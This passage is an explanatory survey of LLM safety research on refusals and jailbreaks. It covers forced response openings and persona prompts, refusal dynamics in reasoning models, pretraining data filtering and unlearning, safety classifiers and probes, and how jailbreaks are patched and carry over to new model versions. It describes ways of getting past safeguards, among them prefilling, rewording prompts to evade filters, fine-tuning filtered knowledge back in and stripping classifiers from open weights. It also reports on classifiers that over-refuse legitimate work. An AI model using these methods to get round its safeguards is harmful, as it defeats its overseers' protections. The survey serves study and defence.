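F stands for all the layers, x₁ … xₜ is the text so far, and W holds the stored lists for every token. A refusal becomes visible in the distribution pₜ, which the network computes from the activations hₜ. These activations depend on the weights and the text. Decoding happens after hₜ is computed, so it cannot change hₜ, but the token it picks affects all later activations.

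The claim that "refusals live in the token distribution" therefore fairly describes what a user can observe and alter through decoding, but it does not fully explain the mechanism. The distribution can favour a harmful answer while the activations still carry a strong harm signal. Kwon's forced openings did not change the activations for the prompt, but changed the outcome through the text that came after it.

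Text before the request can also change the outcome. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models with system prompts describing different personalities. The main tests used greedy decoding, so random sampling played no part. No personality led a model to answer harmful requests without a jailbreak. But one personality raised the success rate of a fixed jailbreak against Llama 2 7B from 2% to 58%. With a different jailbreak, a personality prompt lowered the success rate against Llama 3.1 8B from 54% to 2%. The position of the activations along a refusal-related direction strongly predicted whether a jailbreak would work, but this correlation does not prove that the direction caused the result.

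### Moving the decision into the reasoning

Safety training can also act on the text that reasoning models write before they answer. One common method is deliberative alignment, which trains a model to check a request against written safety rules in its reasoning, as *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) explains. Pathmanathan and Huang describe the steps in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026):

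1. A strong reasoning model receives a request and the relevant safety rules, and writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. The developer removes the rules from the prompt and uses a reward model to filter out poor examples.
3. The model in training learns to produce the reasoning and the answer from the request alone.
4. Reinforcement learning often follows.

The first words of the answer then depend on the reasoning that precedes them. If c is a possible piece of reasoning and x is the request, then

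P(refuse | x) = Σ P(c | x) · P(refuse | x, c)

where the sum runs over every possible c. Suppose that a model writes cautious reasoning 90% of the time and then refuses 99% of the time, but refuses only 10% of the time after other reasoning. It refuses 90.1% of requests overall. Nearly all of its failures begin in the reasoning, before it has written a word of the answer.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi measured this dependence in four open models for *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025). For each of 1,946 harmful and borderline requests, they generated five pieces of reasoning, then five answers from each piece. Answers to the same request varied much less when they shared the same reasoning than when the reasoning differed. In GPT-OSS-20B, answers that shared the same reasoning hardly varied at all.

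Yamaguchi and colleagues then looked more closely at requests whose outcome depended on the reasoning. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined the outcome. Of two first sentences with almost the same meaning, one could lead to an answer nearly every time and the other to a refusal every time. In GPT-OSS-20B, which had received deliberative alignment, the outcome was determined more gradually.

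The outcome is often predictable even earlier. Ri and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations at the first token of the reasoning. Given one case that ended in a refusal and one that ended in an answer, it correctly picked out the refusal 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. The reasoning can still matter, because the prediction is imperfect and Yamaguchi and colleagues chose requests where the reasoning mattered most. But Ri and colleagues also found that about 74% of the apparent changes of mind in the reasoning came when the outcome was already almost certain.

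According to *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), poorly aligned reasoning models keep a strong refusal signal through most of their thinking, then lose it in the last few tokens before the answer.

Written reasoning can also protect a refusal against changes to the activations. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), Yang, Meier and colleagues weakened the refusal signal in one distilled 8-billion-parameter model. The model then answered 70% of harmful requests with no reasoning, but only 39% when its original reasoning stayed in place. When it wrote new reasoning with the signal weakened, it answered 94%. Reasoning can therefore preserve a refusal or help to undo it, depending on what it contains.

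### Measurements that point in different directions

Safety training that includes the reasoning can greatly reduce harmful answers. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that its training cut Qwen3 4B's harmful responses on one test from 38.2% to 9.6%, while average accuracy on reasoning tasks rose from 74.5% to 77.2%. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) compared six safety-trained versions of 7-billion-parameter reasoning models, which resisted 82.7% to 97.7% of attempts, averaged over three types of jailbreak. These results show that the training helped, but not that a model with reasoning is safer than the same model without it.

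*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) made a more direct comparison by turning reasoning on and off in Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 and two Qwen3 models. The rate of explicit refusals changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Reasoning had a larger effect on the wording in Qwen3 32B, where the share of refusals that gave no reason fell from 18.3% to 8.9%.

Ri and colleagues found that the usual outcome was the same with and without reasoning for 70% to 97% of requests. Among the rest, no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. Reasoning made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more of both, while the other three models tended to answer more of both.

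Longer reasoning can weaken refusals. Nolan's *AI reasoning models that can ‘think’ are more vulnerable to jailbreak attacks* (2025) describes a study in which one class of attack succeeded 27% of the time with minimal reasoning and at least 80% of the time with extended reasoning.

#### A comparison of 32 models

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, published in January 2026, covers the widest range of models. Researchers at Huawei tested 32 open models from 13 families, using five sets of harmful requests, 56 jailbreak techniques and the models' default sampling settings. They made 4.6 million calls to models. A safety model judged each response nine times, and the researchers used the majority verdict.

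The three safest models, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B, all reason before they answer. The ranking does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the model families also differ in their safety training. Size did not reliably predict safety, though in most families the larger models were more vulnerable.

Models that can work with or without thinking allow a closer comparison. The table shows their unsafe responses to one set of requests, without any forced opening.

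| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on, answer only | Thinking on, reasoning or answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 8.8% | 11.5% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.0% | 13.3% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 6.5% | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.9% | 9.1% | 12.3% |

The last column uses the researchers' measure, which counts a response as unsafe if either its reasoning or its answer is unsafe. By that measure, thinking raised the average rate from 9.3% to 16.3%. When only the answers were counted, thinking raised it to 10.8%, so much of the increase came from harmful material in the reasoning. Whether that material matters depends partly on whether users can see it. Even when only the answers were counted, thinking made all three Qwen models less safe and GLM-4.5-Air safer.

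Thinking helped more consistently against forced openings. On one test with the strongest openings, 35.2% of GPT-OSS-120B's responses were unsafe with thinking off, and none were unsafe with thinking on. Reasoning gives a model more text in which to recover from a bad start, and some published examples show GPT-OSS models doing so.

Learning to reason does not automatically teach a model to use its reasoning that way. One attack that added misleading text to the prompt succeeded 7.9% of the time against Llama 3.1 70B, but 58.6% of the time against a Llama model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning examples from its R1 model. The comparison is inexact because DeepSeek started from the later Llama 3.3 70B. The distilled models in the comparison generally became less safe, whether thinking was on or off. Pathmanathan and Huang found that even deliberative alignment left traces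 of the original model. The aligned models' unsafe responses had activations closer to the original model's than their safe responses did. The researchers generated eight responses to each request and kept the one whose activations differed most from the original's. Without any further training, this reduced attack success by 28% to 35% on average across three tests, compared with generating one response.

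## Protections that decoding cannot reach

A higher temperature, a forced opening or a second model's logits can get past a refusal because the model can often still produce a harmful answer. To guard against this, developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, or run a safety classifier alongside it that blocks harmful text however the software picked the tokens.

### Knowledge the model never had

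Refusal training mostly makes a model unlikely to start a harmful answer. Developers can also filter documents on a dangerous subject out of the pretraining data, which makes a harmful answer unlikely to be correct because the model has had little chance to learn what a correct one would contain.

Suppose a useful answer needs six details, and a model that lacks the knowledge picks each one at random from ten plausible options. It will get all six right about once in a million answers. Drawing a million samples would not help much, because a person who needs the model for the facts can't tell which answer is correct, even though anyone can tell which answers aren't refusals. Logit arithmetic could bring in the facts from a second model that has them, but asking that model directly would be simpler.

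In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some with and some without text on biology that could help someone build a weapon. A keyword search kept every document with fewer than two blocklisted terms, about 92% of the pretraining text. A small classifier could then check the rest, but the strictest filter skipped this step and removed all of it. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

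The usual test of such knowledge is a set of multiple-choice questions on related but fairly harmless biology. A model can score 46% just by always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

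Anthropic's first published attempt had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. This cut the model's lead over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by a third.

Removing whole documents is imprecise, because a harmless article can contain a few sentences on the forbidden subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead hid individual tokens from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small have too little knowledge of weapons to measure, so the experiments used medicine in place of a dangerous subject. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, and one described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Scores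 in biology fell slightly, and those in other subjects held up. Models trained with token filtering needed about 7,000 times as much computing as unfiltered models to predict medical text equally well, compared with only about 30 times as much when whole documents were filtered.

Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports the same trend for models with up to 5 billion parameters.

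A model can learn to refuse questions on a subject it knows almost nothing about. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions and answer ordinary ones. On new medical questions, the model that had never seen the medical tokens refused twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

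Filtering training data seems to work better for removing facts than for preventing behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues note that some jailbreaks worked more easily on earlier models trained without toxic text than on unfiltered models. They suspect that a model can produce insults, for example, without any precise knowledge that a filter could remove.

Outsiders know little about how companies use these methods. OpenAI's documentation for an open-weight model mentions filtering out hazardous biology, according to Fortune (2025), but developers rarely publish what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

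### Putting the knowledge back

The simplest way to restore a missing fact is to write it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues made 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Their filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract, because they could still read and reason about text on the subject. Someone who already has the right document needs the model less, but an assistant with web search could find it for them.

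A second method, circuit breaking, made up for this weakness by fine-tuning the model so that harmful text no longer produces its usual activations. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when the abstract was in the prompt. But every combination of defences failed when O'Brien and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on the filtered-out subject and then supplied the abstract.

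Fine-tuning alone took longer to work. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens of relevant text, while earlier safeguards added after pretraining usually failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate that a run of that length costs about $50 in computing.

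Training text may cost far more. O'Brien and colleagues note that the makers of the biology test and its accompanying documents spent over $200,000 on their whole collection, and truly dangerous documents would probably be harder to assemble. For some subjects, though, the data is public. Maiwald and colleagues studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of sentences, and removed viral proteins from the training data. In the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this clearly worsened predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored almost all of the lost performance for at most about $80, with larger models costing more.

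### Unlearning after training

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge that a model already has. Most methods fine-tune the model on the material it should forget. Some reverse ordinary training, so that each step makes the material harder to predict. Another method, RMU, pushes the model's activations for that material towards a random pattern and is designed to leave its other activations unchanged.

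Unlearned knowledge often comes back quickly, even by accident. Circuit breaking works similarly to unlearning, and when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a circuit-broken model on general encyclopaedia text, its biology scores soon recovered. The filtered models' scores did not change, because the text contained no hazardous biology for them to learn. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies syntax as a hidden cause of harmless text bringing back forgotten material.

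The advantage of filtering depends on the kind of filter and on the measure. At 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford needed 13 times as many tokens to undo token removal as to undo RMU, but only 1.5 times as many to undo document filtering. They counted the knowledge as restored once the model predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model did. That is probably an easier target than answering exam questions, since a model can pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers before it learns many facts.

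In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined the two ideas by suppressing knowledge during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps on filtered text, they took one step that made some of the removed medical documents harder to predict. The table shows how much medical text it then took to train models with about 1 billion parameters to predict as well as a model trained on unfiltered text.

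| Protection | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

Suppression made the knowledge about 20 times harder to restore than filtering alone, but the model did somewhat worse on biology questions. Still, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. So far, these methods make restoring knowledge harder but not impossible.

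### How a safety classifier learns and acts

A safety classifier leaves the model's knowledge alone and judges the text going in and coming out. In January 2025, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described how Anthropic trains them:

1. The developer writes a constitution, here a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals is not.
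2. A language model without safety training writes requests in each category, along with answers to them.
3. Software adds variety by translating and rewording these examples and by wrapping them in known types of jailbreak. Another model generates new attacks.
4. The developer mixes in harmless conversations and fine-tunes a language model to tell the two groups apart.

The input classifier reads the request. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and, after each token, estimates the probability pₜ that the complete answer will be harmful. Its training minimises

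λ · (ordinary next-token loss) + Σₜ [−y · log pₜ − (1 − y) · log(1 − pₜ)]

where y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and λ sets how much the classifier must keep its general ability to predict text. The sum covers every position, so the classifier learns to recognise a harmful answer from its first part.

When the estimate passes a threshold, the software stops the answer. It can't undo a stop if later text turns out to be harmless, so in the last part of training each pₜ becomes the highest estimate up to that point. The classifier only produces a score, and ordinary code has to act on it. In one test, a fault in that code let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

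The step that picks a token therefore gains a condition:

xₜ₊₁ = a token that decoding picks from the model's distribution, if the classifier's score is below the threshold; otherwise stop

Temperature, token bans and forced openings change the text that the classifier reads, but they don't change its weights or its threshold. They can still help a user get past the classifier, because generating many different answers gives it more chances to miss one.

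### Accuracy and cost

Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer added, using a sample of the prompts that hired testers had written to attack the system. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and ordinary safety training reduced this to about 14%. Adding an input classifier reduced it to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The 16% rate was low because many testers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers. That early system also refused about 44% of the traffic from Anthropic's chat application, which was far too much for real use.

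A more practical version covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic reports that it reduced attack success from 86% to 4.4% on a set of computer-generated jailbreaks. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or only about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled. Refusals rose more for questions about chemistry.

The first design judged requests and answers separately, which left it open to attacks that split or disguise harmful content so that neither the request nor the answer looks suspicious alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange" classifier that reads the request and answer together. To save computing, it then put a less demanding check in front of this classifier.

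In the final version, this check is a probe, a simple formula applied to activations the protected model already computes. For a 27-billion-parameter model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion. A probe can act on a harm signal like the one Kwon measured, even when the model fails to refuse.

A harmful answer often begins harmlessly, which complicates training the probe. If half of the answers with a certain beginning turn out to be harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe's estimate at that point to 50%, even though the text so far is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each position by exp(zₜ), where zₜ is the probe's score averaged over 16 tokens. A position with a score of 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a score of −4, so the probe receives almost no penalty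 for classifying the beginning as harmless.

The probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the software combines the two scores. The table compares four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that drew reasonably detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| System | Computing, relative to the first | Serious vulnerabilities found | Live traffic refused |
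|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is clear, and Anthropic says the final system uses roughly 1% of the computing needed to run the model. The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the last three systems. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, and they would have found about two at the exchange classifier's rate.

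Anthropic also describes the final refusal rate, measured on traffic in December 2025, as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The improvement looks smaller in the table, because the older design refused only 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues ran it again. The original figure came from a different classifier with a different threshold. A developer can lower the refusal rate by raising the threshold, at the risk of missing more attacks.

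### Telling a block from a refusal

Claude Opus 5.5 runs one classifier for biology and another for cybersecurity. When either blocks a request, Anthropic's interface returns a successful response with the stop reason "refusal" and a separate field that names the policy area. If the model itself declines, the interface returns its refusal as ordinary text. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists these as separate types of refusal, alongside a third in which the interface rejects the input with an error code.

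A classifier can also block an answer partway through, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells programmers to discard any text already received. Programmers can have the interface automatically send a blocked request to another Claude model, so the user may get an answer without learning that a classifier stopped the first attempt.

Even programmers can't always tell whether the model or a classifier refused a request. According to a billing guide Anthropic published in June 2026, both kinds of refusal can carry the "refusal" label, and the policy category identifies the classifier. But Anthropic also says this category is sometimes empty.

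People who use the finished product usually know less about where a refusal came from. In September 2025, Anthropic's interface sent no message with a block, so each application's developer had to write one. The interface now supplies a short explanation, but developers can still replace it. A user who reads "I can't help with that" could therefore be seeing the model's own sentence or a line that a programmer wrote for every block.

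This limits the claim that refusals come from the token probabilities. A classifier scores text using its own trained weights, but software applies the rule that stops the model mid-response when the score exceeds a threshold. The same request can therefore fail on Claude Fable 5 and succeed on Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but lacks Fable 5's classifiers. A researcher who counts a hosted model's refusals at several temperatures without separating out the classifier blocks is partly measuring the classifiers, which temperature does not control.

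### Coverage, mistakes and open weights

Classifiers cover only the subjects that their developer chose. Anthropic's categories are cybersecurity, biology, the development of competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and other harms. For most other requests, refusals still depend on the model's own training, as does hedging. Protection also varies between companies, as FAR.AI found when it ran the same attacks on four leading models (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

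Classifiers also block legitimate work. Anthropic warns that useful life sciences research can trigger its biology classifier, and that ordinary security work can trigger its cybersecurity classifier. The error rate differs by subject. As of September 2026, according to Anthropic's help pages, customers pay for requests that the biology classifier blocks before any output, because its false alarms are rare, but not for requests that the cybersecurity classifier blocks at that stage. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

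A classifier doesn't protect an open-weight model once someone else is running it. It is a separate program, or a few lines of code that read the activations, and Maiwald and colleagues point out that whoever runs the model can remove it. But gaps left by filtering the training data stay in the downloaded weights until someone supplies the missing facts or pays to train them back in.

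## How jailbreaks are patched and how long they last

A company that hosts a model can change its protections at any time, so a jailbreak that works one month may fail the next. Its lifespan depends on how soon the company learns about it and what the company then changes.

### The patching cycle

Someone who finds a jailbreak can share it, keep it secret or report it to the developer. In ChatGPT's first year, many people shared theirs openly. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted on Reddit, Discord and other sites between December 2022 and December 2023. Most of the 803 accounts posted only one, but 28 kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days.

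A developer that learns of a jailbreak can retrain the model to refuse it, but this is slow and expensive. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) reports that the safety training of deployed models is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks. Developers can update a separate safety classifier much more often. They can also close the accounts of people they catch using a jailbreak, which stops those people but leaves the weakness open to everyone else.

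Attackers then look for a way round the patch. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the UK AI Security Institute, describes attackers and defenders as evolving together. A fixed prompt is easy to block because a classifier can learn to recognise its text, but an attacker with a method for generating prompts, such as a program that keeps altering a prompt until the model complies, can replace it.

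Developers can sometimes block a whole jailbreak method at once. For example, if a hosted model stops accepting prefilled answers, rewording the prompt won't restore prefilling.

### Three versions of GPT-3.5

Shen and colleagues measured the effect of an early patch to ChatGPT. They sorted the jailbreak prompts into groups with similar wording and took five from each of 11 major groups. They tried these 55 prompts, and 129 from smaller groups, on three versions of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released in 2023. The test questions covered 13 subjects that OpenAI's policy restricted. The table shows the share of attempts that got an answer.

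| Version | No jailbreak | Major groups, average | Major groups, best prompt | Smaller groups, average | Smaller groups, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| 13 June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| 6 November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The June version made almost no difference. In the November version, 39 of the 55 prompts from the major groups (70.9%) worked less than 10% of the time. Three prompts from the smaller groups still worked more than 80% of the time, perhaps because OpenAI had not come across them.

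OpenAI seems to have taught the system to recognise the jailbreak prompts rather than to judge the questions more strictly. The model was as willing as before to answer the same questions without a jailbreak. With a prompt from one of the major groups added, it was only about a quarter as likely to answer as when asked plainly. The November version refused to say what 1 + 1 is when the question came inside one of the blocked prompts. Shen and colleagues suspected an undisclosed safeguard but could not tell whether it was in the model's weights or in a separate filter.

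Rewording a jailbreak prompt can get it past a safeguard that recognises specific wording. Small automatic changes raised the average success rate of the major groups' prompts from 10.3% to as much as 38.8%, and that of the best prompt from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. Fewer than ten rewordings were usually enough to beat the original prompt's success rate.

These averages cover questions that vary widely in seriousness. GPT-3.5 answered 41% of them without a jailbreak, largely because they included subjects such as political lobbying and legal advice. The March version answered 5.3% of questions about illegal activity without a jailbreak and 51.7% with one.

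### Old prompts and new searches

*Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which tested 17 methods on eight models using 160 questions, shows that a method can last much longer than the prompts it produces. One popular human-written prompt worked 99% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 13% on Llama 2 7B, but never on Llama 3 8B or Llama 3.1 8B. Both newer models answered 39% of the questions when asked plainly, so the prompt itself must have triggered refusals, as the blocked prompts did in GPT-3.5.

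The most successful method was an automated search that adjusts a prompt for each question. Chu and colleagues ran it separately on each model. They also tested the prompts it had produced for Vicuna, an open model with little safety training, unchanged on the other models.

| Target model | No jailbreak | Prompts made for Vicuna | Prompts made for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 31% | 21% | 88% |
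| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 36% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 35% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 38% | 71% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 | 44% | 99% | 100% |

On the three Llama models, the old prompts did worse than no jailbreak, while a new search succeeded on most questions. A developer that tested only the old prompts would have thought these models were safe from the method. On the two OpenAI models, the old prompts worked almost as well as new ones.

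The search worked less well on Llama 3.1 than on Llama 3, so developers can make a method less effective as well as block the prompts it produces. The high rates without a jailbreak show that many of the questions were mild, so the differences between columns matter more than the totals.

### Classifiers that go out of date

Piet and colleagues measured how quickly a jailbreak detector loses accuracy as new prompts appear. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, dated between February and December 2023. Some jailbreaks came from Shen and colleagues' collection, and others from a website where users voted on prompts. Piet and colleagues sampled each day's jailbreaks from the website in proportion to their votes, to imitate how a popular jailbreak spreads.

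A detector trained on the first month of data initially missed 0.2% of jailbreaks. Nine months later, it missed 5.5%. Many of the jailbreaks it still caught were posted long after its training ended, so new prompts evidently had a lot in common with old ones.

This similarity allowed the detector to be retrained each week on its own labels for the new requests. With the detector set to flag 0.1% of harmless requests by mistake, weekly retraining reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%. With 1% of harmless requests flagged, the share fell from 2.0% to 0.2%. People had to label only the first month of data, and the result was as good as retraining each week on human labels.

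Retraining a detector on its own labels works only while jailbreaks change gradually. If the detector mistakes an entirely new kind of jailbreak for a harmless request, retraining will reinforce the mistake. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second system that separates a suspected jailbreak from the request inside it, combines the jailbreak with other harmful questions and checks whether a model answers them. This system missed 4.1% of jailbreaks while flagging 1% of harmless requests, but it caught some new types that the first had missed.

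The study assumes that attackers do not know about the detector or try to evade it. It covers only prompts written by people and sent in a single message. An attacker who runs an automated search against the detector could make it outdated much faster.

### A jailbreak that outlived its model

A jailbreak written for one model can still work on its successor. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) describes tests that researchers at the non-profit FAR.AI ran on the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026. The model refused every harmful request they asked plainly, on subjects that included chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. They then added, unchanged, a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on every request.

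The researchers used DeepSeek's hosted service, where the company could have put a classifier in front of the model. The service let them write the opening of the model's response, and this attack succeeded 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and programming, so its harmful answers could be detailed.

DeepSeek can still patch its hosted service, but the public jailbreak will keep working on downloaded copies. Struppek and colleagues see this as a particular danger of fixed prompts, because people with little skill can reuse the same prompt for many different requests.

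### Which jailbreaks carry over to a new version

Developers make new versions either by training an existing base model further or by pretraining a new one. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Chang, Kuo and colleagues tested how much the base model matters. They started with 75 base models of 1 billion parameters, three for each of 25 sets of pretraining data. The three models trained on each set differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial weights and the order of the training text. The researchers then gave two copies of each base model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, making 150 models in all.

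Each model then produced 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and a judge model recorded how often the tested model failed to refuse. The table compares pairs of models. A correlation of 1 would mean that a prompt's success on one model perfectly predicted its success on the other. The last column shows how many of the prompts that worked at least 90% of the time on one model also did so on the other.

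| What the two models share | Correlation | Reliable prompts that carry over |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same pretraining data, but different base models | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither the base model nor the pretraining data | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Changing the base model made much more difference than changing its data. Part of the loss between models with the same base is probably noise, because with only 20 responses a prompt near the 90% line can fall on either side of it.

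The random seed did not explain the pattern. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with the same seed, data order and initial weights, the resulting models had a correlation of only 0.844 with each other and the original. Tiny differences in the processors' arithmetic seem to have changed which jailbreaks worked. A developer that repeats its own training with the same settings can therefore still get a model with different weaknesses.

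The ranking of jailbreaks changed even more. Of 91 reusable templates, the same one worked best on both models in 67% of pairs with the same base, but in only 27% of pairs with different bases and the same data.

These results suggest that if a developer keeps its base model and repeats the same safety training, nearly all the old jailbreaks will still work. The developer has to train against them specifically. Chang and colleagues did not test such patches, so their figures do not show how well one would work.

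Changing the base model changes which jailbreaks work best, but the old ones still work. The 10% of prompts that worked most often on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model with the same data and a different base. Developers need to test old jailbreaks on the new model and also search for new ones, since the old list may not include the new model's worst weakness.

The judge model missed many refusals, and a check against human labels lowered its estimate of the average success rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. However, the same pattern appeared when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand. It also held for models with 150 million and 300 million parameters. Nobody has repeated the experiment on models close in size to the leading commercial ones, where each additional pretraining run would be very expensive.

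### The Fable 5 jailbreak

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, a jailbreak led the US government to order the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI.

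Most of the public detail about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, points to a similar account by the security specialist Katie Moussouris.

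Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, because less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and said the jailbreak had got through only this margin. The company had an interest in playing down the problem. Anthropic also said the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail, so the two sides' evidence is hard to compare.

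Anthropic then trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in the Amazon report. The Commerce Department lifted the controls, and Fable 5 began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and Poireault (2026) repeated this figure in the trade press article *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

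The figure applies only to that technique. It also doesn't measure how well the classifier works against someone who keeps trying. However, a classifier that blocks a request once will often block it again, and repeated attempts give the company more chances to notice. Anthropic adds that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When it blocks one, Fable 5's service tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. As with the blocked prompts in GPT-3.5, the patch inconveniences some people who were doing nothing wrong.

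The public could use the jailbreak on Fable 5 for about three days. The period was that short only because Anthropic withdrew the whole model while it worked on the patch. The controls lasted 18 days. Anthropic objected that if governments recalled models over a single narrow jailbreak, companies could hardly release any. It expects people will eventually find universal jailbreaks too, although nobody had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June.

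#### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

The dispute was partly about severity, for which the industry had no common standard. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft rates a jailbreak on four points:

- how much it lets people do beyond what other available tools allow
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
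- how easily other people can find it

By Anthropic's description, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two criteria. It would probably score high on the last two, because it was simple to use and easy to think of. An overall rating depends on how these scores are weighted, and companies and governments may disagree about the weights.

### Why researchers have trouble reporting jailbreaks

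A developer can't patch a jailbreak it doesn't know about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (August 2026) that outside researchers often have no safe way to report one. Both have a stake in this, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers.

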